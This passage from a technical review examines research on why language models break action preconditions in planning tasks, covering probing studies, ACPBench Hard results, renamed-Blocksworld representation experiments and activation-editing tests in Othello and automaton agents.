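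Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, separated the effect of problem coverage from that of training length more cleanly. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B to identify applicable actions directly. When they spread the same number of training steps over 1,600 problems instead of 50, the share of Blocksworld questions for which the model listed exactly the right actions rose by 18 percentage points.

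The length of the training sequences made an even bigger difference. The test questions covered states reached after two, four and six actions. A model trained only on six-action sequences got 35 percent of the Blocksworld questions right, while one trained on all three lengths got 77 percent. Preconditions are the same however many actions come before, so the first model had learned something tied to the length of its examples. Training on random walks of two to five steps could easily have the same effect on a planner.

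A model can also satisfy preconditions in an unfamiliar domain and still fail to reach the goal. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten domains, this time with the rules in the prompt. It solved 82.9 percent of new problems in those domains but none in two domains it had never seen. They found relatively few precondition violations in the failed plans. Most of these plans looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The model was trained on plans that reach their goals, so training on random walks isn't the only cause of executable but aimless plans.

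The same study shows that a fine-tuned planner can depend heavily on the format of its training text. When Belcamino and colleagues removed the step numbers and brackets from the plans but kept the actions the same, success on Blocksworld fell from 90 to 4 percent. Success with the original format also varied, from 96 to 50 to 90 percent after one, two and three rounds of training. These scores count successful plans, so they don't show how many of the additional failures were precondition violations.

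### The plans left out of the probing

On the larger Blocksworld problems, the applicability probes remained accurate for all three kinds of training, though far fewer plans were executable. This looks at first like a readout failure, in which the network represents an action as inapplicable but outputs it anyway.

Emami and colleagues analyzed activations and probabilities only for executable plans. Among problems with three to five blocks, this excluded very little. For the models trained on random walks, it removed about five of 166 Blocksworld plans. They repeat the restriction among the study's limitations and make no exception for larger problems.

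There the restriction would exclude most plans. If each size has the same number of problems, only about 23 percent of the plans from the models trained on walks without cycles would remain, and about 31 percent of those from the models trained on optimal plans. With ten blocks, the first figure would be 4 percent, or about two plans per training run. The model made no mistakes in the remaining plans, so it isn't surprising if its activations still separate applicable from inapplicable actions. In the excluded plans, the model may have represented the state incorrectly, and the probes might have failed too.

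Emami and colleagues suggest a follow-up that examines the last applicable step of a plan that later breaks. The models trained on walks without cycles would supply about 200 such plans per run. In plan 2, for example, one would cut the plan after unstack(C, A), then append put-down(C) to one copy and pick-up(A), the action the model wrote, to another. If the probe accepted pick-up(A), the network would probably have the state or the rule wrong. If the probe rejected it, the network would at least recognize the violation after reading the action.

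Testing whether the model had the information in time would also require probing the activation just before it writes "pick-up", for example for whether the hand is full. Even if the probe predicted this correctly, the model's choice might not depend on that information, and Emami and colleagues did not edit the activations to test whether it does.

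## Comparing hidden states with answers on ACPBench Hard

Emami and colleagues probed only plans without violations. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared probes with both right and wrong answers. Their models answered questions about parts of planning, such as which actions are applicable now, rather than writing whole plans. In about a third of cases, a probe classified a proposed answer correctly while the model misjudged it. Two unrelated judgments with the same accuracies would produce almost the same figure, so it does not by itself show widespread readout failure.

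### Eight tasks

The questions come from *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that researchers at IBM built from 13 PDDL domains, including Blocksworld. Each of its eight tasks has ten questions per domain, for 130 questions per task and 1,040 in total. The table gives the scores of o1-preview, the best model overall in their tests.

| Task | What the model must write | o1-preview |
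| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicability | every action that is applicable now | 44% |
| Progression | every fact that a given action makes true or false | 89% |
| Validation | the position of the first inapplicable action in a sequence | 26% |
| Next action | an action that brings the goal one step closer | 80% |
| Reachability | a fact that can never become true | 66% |
| Action reachability | an action that can never become applicable | 12% |
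| Landmarks | a fact that every plan must make true at some point | 56% |
| Justification | a given plan without its unnecessary actions | 46% |

The first three tasks bear most directly on preconditions. These examples come from a domain in which a ferry carries cars between locations, one at a time:

- **Applicability.** The ferry is at location l0 with car c2 on board, and 19 other cars are waiting at l0 and l1. Only two of the 84 conceivable actions are applicable: unloading c2 at l0 and sailing to l1.
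- **Progression.** The ferry is at l1 and unloads c2 there. Two facts become true, that c2 is at l1 and that the ferry is empty. One becomes false, that c2 is on the ferry.
- **Validation.** A sequence loads c2 at l0, unloads it, loads it again, sails to l1 and then loads c2 at l1. The fifth action is inapplicable because c2 is already on board. The correct answer is 4, because the benchmark counts positions from 0.

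o1-preview may have lost many points on validation because of the numbering. In 86 percent of its wrong answers, it was off by exactly one position. Accepting those answers would raise its score from 26 to about 90 percent. It erred in both directions, so it wasn't always counting from 1. The smaller o1-mini scored 78 percent.

Some progression mistakes look like rule failures. For example, o1-preview missed that taking a picture leaves a rover's camera uncalibrated, and that stacking a block makes that block clear. The second mistake is understandable because the block already had nothing on top of it while it was in the hand.

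The standard prompts describe each domain in English but don't list every action's preconditions and effects, so a model has to guess some of them. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL files, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 76 to 88 percent on progression and from 21 to 32 percent on applicability. Missing rules therefore explain some errors on this benchmark, unlike in most of the planning experiments.

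### Listing applicable actions and recognizing them

An answer to an applicability question scores a point only if it lists every applicable action and no others. In the three-block problem, where C starts on A, the correct list is unstack(C, A) and pick-up(B). A model that lists only unstack(C, A) scores zero, even though it has found the best opening move and omitting pick-up(B) violates no precondition. A model that lists both actions and adds pick-up(A) also scores zero, but it has accepted an inapplicable action.

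Kokel and colleagues also tried partial credit, scoring an incomplete list by the fraction of all applicable actions it included, but still giving zero to any list with an inapplicable action. This raised o1-preview's score from 44 to 57 percent, and that of Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, from 10 to 38 percent. Because each incomplete list gets less than a full point, more than 13 percent of o1-preview's lists must have been incomplete but otherwise correct. At most 43 percent can have contained an inapplicable action.

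A model needs only one applicable action at a time to write an executable plan. The next-action task is closer to this than listing all applicable actions, since a correct answer must be both applicable and useful. On the next-action task, o1-preview scored 80 percent and GPT-4o 55 percent, roughly twice their scores on the listing task.

Some of the lowest applicability scores probably come from output limits. DeepSeek R1 scored 5 percent, but it had only 1,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B had 4,000 tokens and got no applicability questions right, although it scored 79 percent on progression.

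Huang and colleagues let their models reason for longer, up to 16,384 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters, scored 39 percent on applicability, 76 percent on progression and 93 percent on validation. It usually found the first violation in a plan it was given, but it less often listed every possible action.

They also compared the open-ended questions with yes-or-no and four-option multiple-choice questions, two easier formats from an earlier version of the benchmark, *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024). The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

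| Task | Open-ended | Four choices | Yes or no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | 45.5% | 49.2% | 71.3% |
| Progression | 46.0% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Reachability | 29.1% | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Landmarks | 24.5% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| Applicability | 15.5% | 78.8% | 81.7% |
| Action reachability | 2.9% | 65.6% | 62.5% |

The models were right about 82 percent of the time when asked whether a particular action was applicable, but they produced a complete and correct list of applicable actions only 15.5 percent of the time. Errors in judging individual actions could be enough to explain this drop. A model that judged each of the 18 actions in the three-block problem independently, with 82 percent accuracy, would get the whole list right only 3 percent of the time. The models did better than that, presumably because most inapplicable actions are easy to rule out.

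Progression shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A model that got each of the four or five changes in a Blocksworld action right 85 percent of the time would get all of them right 44 to 52 percent of the time. The models scored 46 percent on the open-ended questions, but the match is only rough because the number of changes varies between domains.

The yes-or-no score may also overstate how well a model would reject a tempting mistake. For the applicability questions, Kokel and colleagues drew the wrong actions at random from all the inapplicable ones. In one question, eight people each hold an item, and a wrong option has Zoe trading her guitar for Vic's necklace. The prompt lists the necklace as Heidi's, so a model can reject this option by looking up a single fact. When a model breaks a precondition in its own plan, it has rated the inapplicable action highly, often because the goal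 suggests it, as with pick-up(A) in plan 1.

### Two abilities behind the scores

Huang and colleagues examined whether the eight tasks measure one planning ability or several. Their main analysis used nine open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, drawn from the Qwen3.5, Google Gemma 4 and IBM Granite 3.3 families. Each model answered in three ways: immediately, after reasoning, and with files in which it could record visited states and dead ends. They treated each of the 27 combinations of model and method as a separate test-taker.

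They analyzed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. In the version they chose, the probability that test-taker i answers question j correctly is

p = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂),

where θᵢ₁ and θᵢ₂ are the test-taker's two abilities, bⱼ₁ and bⱼ₂ are the question's difficulties on the same two scales, and σ is the same function as in a logistic probe. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a correct answer requires both abilities. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of success is 18 percent, and perfecting the first ability would raise it only to 20 percent.

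Huang and colleagues named the two abilities based on which tasks were hard on each scale, because the mathematics doesn't determine what the abilities are. Operational reasoning means judging whether actions are applicable and what they change, and it matters most for applicability, progression, validation and choosing the next action. Structural enumeration means working out which facts and actions are reachable and what every plan has to pass through.

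Operational reasoning improved with model size and with longer reasoning, while structural enumeration barely changed. In the first version of the study, reasoning before answering raised operational reasoning by 4.02 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.49. On this scale, the increase would raise a 10 percent chance to 86 percent, and the decrease would lower it to about 6 percent. The files helped less than reasoning did. In one comparison, Qwen3.5-27B answered 47 percent of questions correctly without reasoning first, 49 percent with the files and 63 percent after reasoning.

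An executable plan depends mainly on operational reasoning, because each step requires an action that is applicable in the current state. If this is the ability that improves as models get larger and reason for longer, those models should break fewer preconditions. This is consistent with the long correct plans that frontier models write.

The evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker than the evidence that some tasks improve faster than others. The two-ability formula correctly predicted 86.1 percent of the answers left out of the fitting, compared with 84.7 percent for the single-ability formula. Huang and colleagues also report that two abilities do better on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. But their published values correspond to a sample size of nine, the number of models. With a sample size of 27, the number of test-takers,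 the criterion would favor a single ability.

They further argue that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other, because a rival formula that allows this did little better than a single ability. The rival formula was

p = σ(θᵢ₁ + θᵢ₂ − dⱼ),

where dⱼ is the question's difficulty. Only the sum of the two abilities matters here, and a sum is a single number, so this formula could hardly have beaten one ability. A fairer rival would let each question weight the two abilities differently.

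Applicability doesn't fit neatly under operational reasoning either. In the revised study, its difficulty on the enumeration scale was 1.06, compared with 0.50 for reachability and 0.64 for landmarks. This makes sense if the hard part is going through all the possible actions rather than checking any one of them. Huang and colleagues point out that tasks with higher difficulty on this scale also gained more from the yes-or-no format. But they estimated those difficulties from the open-ended answers, so a task with a low open-ended score would tend to show both a high difficulty and a large gain.

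In a direct test of enumeration, Qwen3.5-27B received a verified account of what was reachable. Its reachability score rose from 56.9 to 70.0 percent, but its applicability score rose only from 39.2 to 43.8 percent, a gain of six questions out of 130. When the model had to write a Python program to enumerate the states instead, its applicability score fell to 27.7 percent and its progression score to 13.1 percent. On reachability and landmarks, most failures came from errors in translating the problem into code or in enumerating the states. The programs enumerated the states correctly for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the final answers to all 325 were correct. Mistranslating a rule into code is a kind of rule failure, though a model may mistranslate a rule that it applies correctly when reasoning in words.

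### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

For the probe study, Huang and colleagues gave each model valid and invalid candidate answers. They trained a probe to tell the two apart from the model's hidden states, and compared the probe's judgment of each candidate with the model's own. The results are averages over the Qwen3.5 models and the different ways of answering.

Across tasks, the probe was right 66 percent of the time and the model 50 percent. In 32 percent of samples the probe was right and the model wrong, which Huang and colleagues call an externalization failure. This is close to what a readout failure would look like for a question instead of a plan. In another 18 percent both were wrong, and they call these cases latent-absent, meaning that the hidden states also seem to lack the answer. The remaining two shares follow by subtraction:

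| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe right | 34% | 32% | 66% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% | 34% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If the probe's successes were independent of the model's, the probe would be right and the model wrong in 33 percent of samples (0.66 × 0.50), and both would be wrong in 17 percent (0.34 × 0.50). The observed figures are 32 and 18 percent, so the probe was right in 68 percent of the samples that the model got right and in 64 percent of those it got wrong.

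The 32 percent figure therefore adds almost no information beyond the two overall accuracies. Replacing the probe with a coin toss would still classify 25 percent of samples as "externalization failures". On landmarks, the probe was right only about 58 percent of the time, yet 30 percent of samples fell into this category.

Independence doesn't rule out readout failures. If half of the candidates were valid, a model that is right half the time is doing no better than guessing, and a probe that does better has found information missing from the model's answers. But the case for readout failure then rests entirely on the gap between the probe's 66 percent accuracy and the model's 50 percent. That comparison is uneven, because the probe was trained on labeled examples to recognize which patterns in the hidden states go with valid candidates, and the model had no such training.

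The appendices don't describe the examples used to train this probe, the layer it read or how the researchers separated training from test data. They also don't give the proportion of valid candidates, so it is unclear how far 66 percent exceeds the score a probe could get by always giving the same answer.

Huang and colleagues report controls for a different probe, which predicted question difficulty. In the first version of the study, its prediction error for Qwen3.5-27B was 2.82, compared with 4.59 when they shuffled the difficulties. When they removed the part of the hidden states predictable from simple features, such as the number of possible actions, the error rose to 4.32. Most of the information this probe used was therefore tied to those features. The validity probe might also depend on simple cues, and the same control would show how much.

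Another of their results shows why it matters to keep training and test data separate. In the first version, 50 selected neurons predicted question difficulty better than the whole layer. In the revision, they reselected the neurons within each training set, and the whole layer predicted difficulty better.

Progression had the highest probe accuracy of any task, at 88 percent, and the highest share of externalization failures, at 45 percent of samples, so it looks like the strongest evidence for readout failure. These figures imply that the model's own accuracy was between 43 and 55 percent. Yet the models answered about 85 percent of ordinary yes-or-no questions on progression correctly, nearly matching the probe. The two experiments may differ in their models and questions, but the way the probe study asked for a judgment could account for much of the gap in accuracy. If the model had also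 been right 85 percent of the time in the probe study, independently of the probe, only 13 percent of the samples would have been externalization failures.

Another experiment casts doubt on the two categories. If the model already has the answer in one kind of error and lacks it in the other, supplying the missing information should mostly help with the second kind. But when Huang and colleagues gave the models verified information about reachable states, doing so corrected similar shares of both kinds, 14.3 and 12.2 percent.

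A stronger comparison would train a second classifier on the same labels as the probe, but let it see only the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for valid candidates and 0.7 for invalid ones. It would answer "yes" every time and be right only half the time on a balanced set, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.8 would separate the candidates perfectly. The output probabilities would then contain the information needed to tell the candidates apart, and the model's only fault would be a bias toward "yes". This bias would do little harm in planning, where the model chooses between actions instead of approving each one separately.

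The case for unexpressed knowledge would be much stronger if the hidden-state probe still did clearly better than this classifier in domains left out of its training, and also beat a classifier that used only simple features of the question.

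## A reasoning model learning the rules of a renamed Blocksworld

In ordinary Blocksworld, a model can guess much of an action's rule from the action's name. It may already know from its training text that picking up a block requires an empty hand, so a correct plan doesn't show that it took this rule from the prompt. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the actions unrelated or misleading names, then examined the activations of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as it worked on the renamed puzzles. The activations for an action's new name gradually came to reflect the action's role in the puzzle. If this adaptation is slow or goes wrong, a model could get the rules wrong even when the prompt states them in full.

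### An action called Attack

PlanBench includes a renamed version of Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, on which most models without extended reasoning solve almost nothing. Its best-known set of names turns picking up a block into an attack:

| | Ordinary name | New name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | pick-up(x) | Attack x |
| Preconditions | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | Province x, Planet x, Harmony |
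| Adds | holding(x) | Pain x |
| Deletes | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | Province x, Planet x, Harmony |

Unstacking becomes Feast, putting down becomes Succumb and stacking becomes Overcome. Plan 2 from the three-block problem, in which the hand picks up A while still holding C, now begins "feast C from A, attack A". Feast makes Harmony false and Attack requires it to be true, so the second step violates a precondition. The everyday meanings of these words don't suggest either rule, but the prompt lists every precondition and effect, so a model can work out from the text alone that the step is impossible.

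Kharlapenko and colleagues rewrote each of 300 four-block puzzles with 15 different sets of new names. With ordinary names, QwQ solved 96 percent of the puzzles and used about 3,600 tokens per puzzle. With the Attack names, it solved 35 percent and used about 16,200 tokens per puzzle. The limit was 24,576 tokens, so QwQ may have reached it on some of the puzzles it failed.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of names. The table shows a selection, including some from five further sets that the researchers tried later.

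| New names for pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
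| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

QwQ recognized the puzzles with random strings for names (first row) as Blocksworld, translated the names back and finished in about 2,000 tokens, perhaps because its training data included a similar version. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore left this set out of their analysis of activations. QwQ still failed 35 percent of these puzzles, compared with 4 percent under ordinary names, so working out which action was which did not make them as easy as the originals.

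In the other 14 main sets, all made of real words, accuracy ranged from 5 to 48 percent, with an average of about 25. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words from a single familiar setting, such as gardening, are hard to detach from their usual meanings. The lowest scores fit this explanation, as does the 7 percent accuracy with names that reverse the meaning, where "release" stands for picking up and "grasp" for putting down. The cooking words fit less well, since accuracy with them was slightly above average.

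QwQ solved 96 percent of the puzzles with the original names but only 29 percent with nonsense words such as "flixate". Nonsense words have no everyday meaning to mislead the model, so most of the drop seems to come from losing helpful names. Misleading names can lower the score further, and reversed names lowered it by another 22 points. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 35 games, where dictionary words were the hardest replacements and random strings the easiest.

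### A vector for each action

To follow what QwQ represented, Kharlapenko and colleagues computed a vector for each action at intervals of 200 tokens. For Attack, they found every recent occurrence of "attack" in the reasoning, took the activations at those tokens and at the token just before, and averaged them over many puzzles. The resulting vector, r, still contains a lot that all four actions have in common, such as being a verb in a puzzle about blocks. They removed this by subtracting the average of the four actions' vectors, a step called centering:

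c(pick-up) = r(pick-up) − [r(pick-up) + r(put-down) + r(stack) + r(unstack)] / 4.

Centering the vectors leaves whatever distinguishes Attack from Succumb, Overcome and Feast. Finally, the researchers averaged the centered vectors for the same action across all the sets of names. This should mostly cancel out meanings specific to one name, such as violence in "attack" or light in "illuminate", and leave a shared vector for picking up a block. They did the same for the facts.

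Early in the reasoning, the vectors for the same action under different names were dissimilar. Their similarity rose and then leveled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the point where QwQ typically stopped examining single actions and began to chain them together. In the deeper layers, the vectors clustered by action rather than by name.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that the vectors for different actions became increasingly opposed, which they took as a sign that the model was actively distinguishing between the actions. Centering produces this effect by itself. The four centered vectors sum to zero, so a vector that becomes more similar to one of them must on average become less similar to the other three, at least when they have similar lengths.

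Vectors can distinguish the actions without encoding what each action requires. The vectors for stacking and unstacking were closer to each other than to those for picking up and putting down. Stacking and unstacking both involve two blocks, but stacking requires a full hand and unstacking an empty one. If the vectors mainly encoded preconditions, unstacking should have been closer to picking up than to stacking, since unstacking and picking up both require a clear block and an empty hand.

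The comparison with ordinary Blocksworld raises a similar doubt. When QwQ worked on puzzles with ordinary names, its vectors barely resembled the shared ones at first and became similar only as it reasoned. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that the model refines its representations of even familiar actions. But QwQ presumably already has a good idea of what picking up a block requires, so a vector for that requirement should have resembled the shared one from the start. The vectors may reflect how QwQ uses an action while planning more than what the action requires.

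Some of the convergence could also be a by-product of how transformers process text. The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* re-examines an earlier experiment, whose method Kharlapenko and colleagues extended. In that experiment, a model processed random walks over a grid of words, and its activations came to mirror the grid. The post shows that if each word starts with a random vector, adding the average of its neighbors' vectors is enough to produce the same grid. Attention mixes in information from the previous token in much the same way. This objection applies only partly to QwQ. Mixing in words that stay the same across sets of names, such as step numbers, could make the vectors more alike, but mixing in neighboring action names wouldn't, because those differ from one set to the next.

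Convergence also isn't enough to solve the puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues fed QwQ's reasoning to its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the base model's vectors converged almost as quickly as QwQ's. But on its own, the base model solved 21 percent of the ordinary puzzles and none of those with the Attack names. They saw the same convergence in a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek R1, which solved 8 percent of the puzzles with those names. They suggest that language models in general adapt to new meanings given enough text, and that reasoning models have the advantage of writing that text themselves.

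Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with random walks over grids and lines of words in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. Open models did well when they could continue a walk directly, but much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply. Their activations encoded the layout equally well in both cases. So finding out whether QwQ uses its action vectors requires changing them.

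### Adding, replacing and subtracting

In the first intervention, Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ a head start. They took the first 2,500 tokens of its reasoning on a puzzle and altered the activations for action and fact names in the last 1,000 of those tokens. Each activation h became

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

rescaled to its original length, where v was the vector for that action or fact after 7,000 tokens of reasoning on puzzles that QwQ had solved. QwQ then continued on its own. They tested about 100 new puzzles for each set of names, changing one layer at a time. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors.

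| Layer changed | Vectors from the same names | Shared vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | +1.6 ± 0.8 | +1.8 ± 1.0 |
| 30 | +0.6 ± 1.3 | +1.4 ± 1.2 |
| 40 | +0.6 ± 0.9 | +1.4 ± 0.6 |
| 50 | +0.4 ± 1.0 | +0.9 ± 0.6 |

The largest of these gains is fewer than two more puzzles solved in 100. Both results for layer 20 and the result for the shared vectors at layer 40 are statistically significant at the usual threshold, but none of the eight results would be after a standard correction for the number of tests. Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The shared vectors did 2.1 points better than that, with a standard error of about 1.5 points if the two errors are independent. Accuracy with the Attack names rose by as much as 11 points, but that is the best result from four layers, for the set of names with the largest gains.

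A small effect is unsurprising because QwQ develops similar vectors by itself a few thousand tokens later, so the intervention can only supply them earlier.

The controls make the gains harder to interpret. Random vectors also raised accuracy in layers 10 and below. Kharlapenko and colleagues think the noise weakened the words' everyday meanings, which would fit the low scores for misleading names. In a smaller test, they gave each name the vector of a different action. This lowered accuracy between about layers 5 and 20, as expected if the match between name and vector matters. But from layer 30 onward, the wrong vectors helped about as much as the right ones, so the gain at layer 40 is weak evidence that QwQ benefited from a better representation of the particular action.

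For the second intervention, the researchers replaced the activations for all action and fact names between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 with vectors built only from the shared ones. QwQ did better with these name-independent vectors than when the same vectors were assigned to the wrong names, so it matters which vector goes with which action. But QwQ stayed reasonably accurate even when every action had the same vector. It could presumably work out the actions again from the rules in the prompt and from what it wrote after token 4,000, since both were left intact.

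The third intervention tested whether QwQ needs what it has learned. Over the same stretch of reasoning, the researchers subtracted each action's learned vector from its activations in layers 10 to 30. Accuracy was 2.9 ± 1.06 points lower than when they subtracted mismatched vectors. When they stopped at layer 20, the difference was 2.3 ± 0.99 points. This is the most direct evidence that QwQ uses the vectors, though the difference is again only about three puzzles in 100.

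### How much this explains about violations

The interventions change only how QwQ represents the names, not the puzzle or the text of the prompt. Since this affects how many puzzles it solves, learning what the actions mean is probably part of the difficulty, and some failures are likely to be rule failures. The experiments don't show how many, because Kharlapenko and colleagues counted solved puzzles rather than precondition violations.

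The vectors also contain little about the current state, because averaging over many puzzles removes whatever is specific to one position. The vector for Province therefore can't show which blocks are clear.

The recorded reasoning could help show which violations are rule failures. Researchers could run a validator on QwQ's failed plans, select those whose first error is attacking without Harmony, and compare their vectors for "attack" and "harmony" with the vectors from solved puzzles that used the same names. If the vectors from the failed plans were further from the shared vectors, a rule failure would be the likely cause. Researchers could also check whether the vectors for the gardening words, with 5 percent of puzzles solved, converged less than those for the words with 48 percent solved. Kharlapenko and colleagues report neither comparison.

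When Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B on renamed tasks, they limited its answers to 2,048 tokens, which may have been too few for it to learn the new names. QwQ's vectors took about 7,000 tokens to settle. If Qwen needs nearly as many to adapt to new names, it had to plan before it had properly learned the rules.

More time to learn the names may not be enough, though, because a model can work out the rules and still not apply them reliably while it plans. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found that DeepSeek R1 could usually recover what renamed symbols meant when asked, and planned well using its own translation, but often failed when it planned directly with the new names.

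## Does a decoded state determine the action?

Suppose a model writes unstack(C, A), pick-up(A), and a probe applied just before the second action indicates that the hand is full. This result suggests a readout failure but doesn't establish one, because a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Testing this requires editing the activations, and the best example of such a test comes from a small network that learned the board game Othello.

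### Editing the board in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The games were given only as lists of squares, so the network never saw a board or the rules. The move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. They trained a second network on games that never started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 percent, so memorizing games can't explain the result.

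The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent of squares. The best probes with one extra layer misclassified 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent when applied to an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the activations at the latest move until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, for example from white to black. They then had the network predict the next move. If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's N highest-rated moves should be exactly those. The error score is the number of legal moves missing from this list plus the number of illegal moves on it. Over 1,000 positions, the average score was 0.12, compared with 2.68 for predictions made without the edit. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal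 one and so adds two to the score, so at least 94 percent of the edited positions had no errors. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that could never arise in play, where the average score fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

A single edit was not enough. In one example, the next layer changed the square back, presumably because it drew on information from before the edit. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network onward.

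Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same board. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the colors swap these roles after every move. A linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" was right about 99.6 percent of squares, while one for colors never got much above 75 percent. The earlier linear probes had failed because they looked for the wrong categories. With the right ones, the researchers could change a square by adding a single vector at each layer:

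h′ = h + αv,

where v is the probe's direction for the new contents and α sets the strength of the edit. This reduced the error score from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

In the second half of a game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could decode the whole board. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, with an error score of 0.11, so the network probably still uses the board but combines it with some shortcuts.

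Researchers have since decoded the Othello board from larger models too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report decoding the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. This shows that the models encode the board, but not that they use it to choose moves.

The Othello edits are convincing because the rules of the game determined in advance which moves should be legal after each edit. A random change would hardly ever produce the exact set of legal moves for a board with one square changed. A planning study should likewise use the PDDL rules to work out in advance how an edit should change the next action.

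### Decodable states and poor control

A network can represent the state and still act badly. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied agents that try to steer a hidden automaton, a simple machine that updates its state after each symbol. The agent sees the symbols but not the state. It chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, and the symbols on the other steps are random. It earns a reward only if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. In one task, this means the sequence must end in 101. Most of the agents were small recurrent networks that learned from this reward alone.

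Because Allchin knew each automaton's rules, he could calculate the best achievable success rate and probe for the true state at every step. Agents with similarly poor rewards differed in how accurately the probe could decode the state. In a task based on the checksum in product barcodes, the probe was only 3 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state, although a network of the same design could learn to predict the state when trained directly to do so. Allchin calls this a perception gap. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe was 62 points more accurate than guessing the most common state, but the agent achieved only 41 percent of the best possible success rate. He calls this a planning gap.

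The two gaps resemble a state-tracking failure and a readout failure, but a planning gap doesn't show that the agent ignores the state. Allchin tested whether agents trained on the 101 task use the decoded state. He edited their activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed to the one the automaton's rules predicted. Over five training runs, it did in 4 to 47 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 percent for random edits of the same size. Three runs did better than the random edits and two did not. Agents with the same kind of gap can therefore differ in whether the decoded state affects their actions.

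Allchin also tested seven agents whose training included an extra task of predicting the true state. In these agents, the edits produced the predicted symbol in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for random edits. The best of the five runs, at 47 percent, was therefore within the range of agents that clearly use the state. It may have controlled poorly for another reason, such as not having learned which symbol to choose in each state.

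### Information in one place, used from another

A language model can also store the same information at several tokens and use only one of the copies. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for this in models that were given a line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and wrote a second line to rhyme with it. They trained linear probes on activations at the line break to predict the second line's last word, typically about eight tokens later. In the largest models of all three families they tested, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, these probes did clearly better than probes trained on activations at the next token.

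They then ran the same prompt with a different final word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and copied activations from that run into the original one. If the model used the copied activations, its second line should rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied the activations from every layer at one position.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
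| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Copying a single layer showed the same pattern, peaking at 63 percent at layer 33. Five attention heads, which carry information from the rhyme word to the line break, accounted for about 90 percent of this effect. In the tests at the last word, activations from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the new rhyme, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the switch there. The tests used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the others is too large to be chance.

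Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B can still rhyme. They refer back to the word "fright" when producing the rhyme, and the copy at the line break seems to have little effect. A researcher who edited only the line break might wrongly conclude that these models do not use the rhyme.

The same mistake is possible in Blocksworld. After unstack(C, A), a probe may detect a full hand at the closing bracket, even though the model uses the word "unstack" to get this fact when it writes its next action. Editing the activations at the bracket would then not change that action, even in a model that never picks up a second block while holding one.

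### Comparing moves with a decoded map

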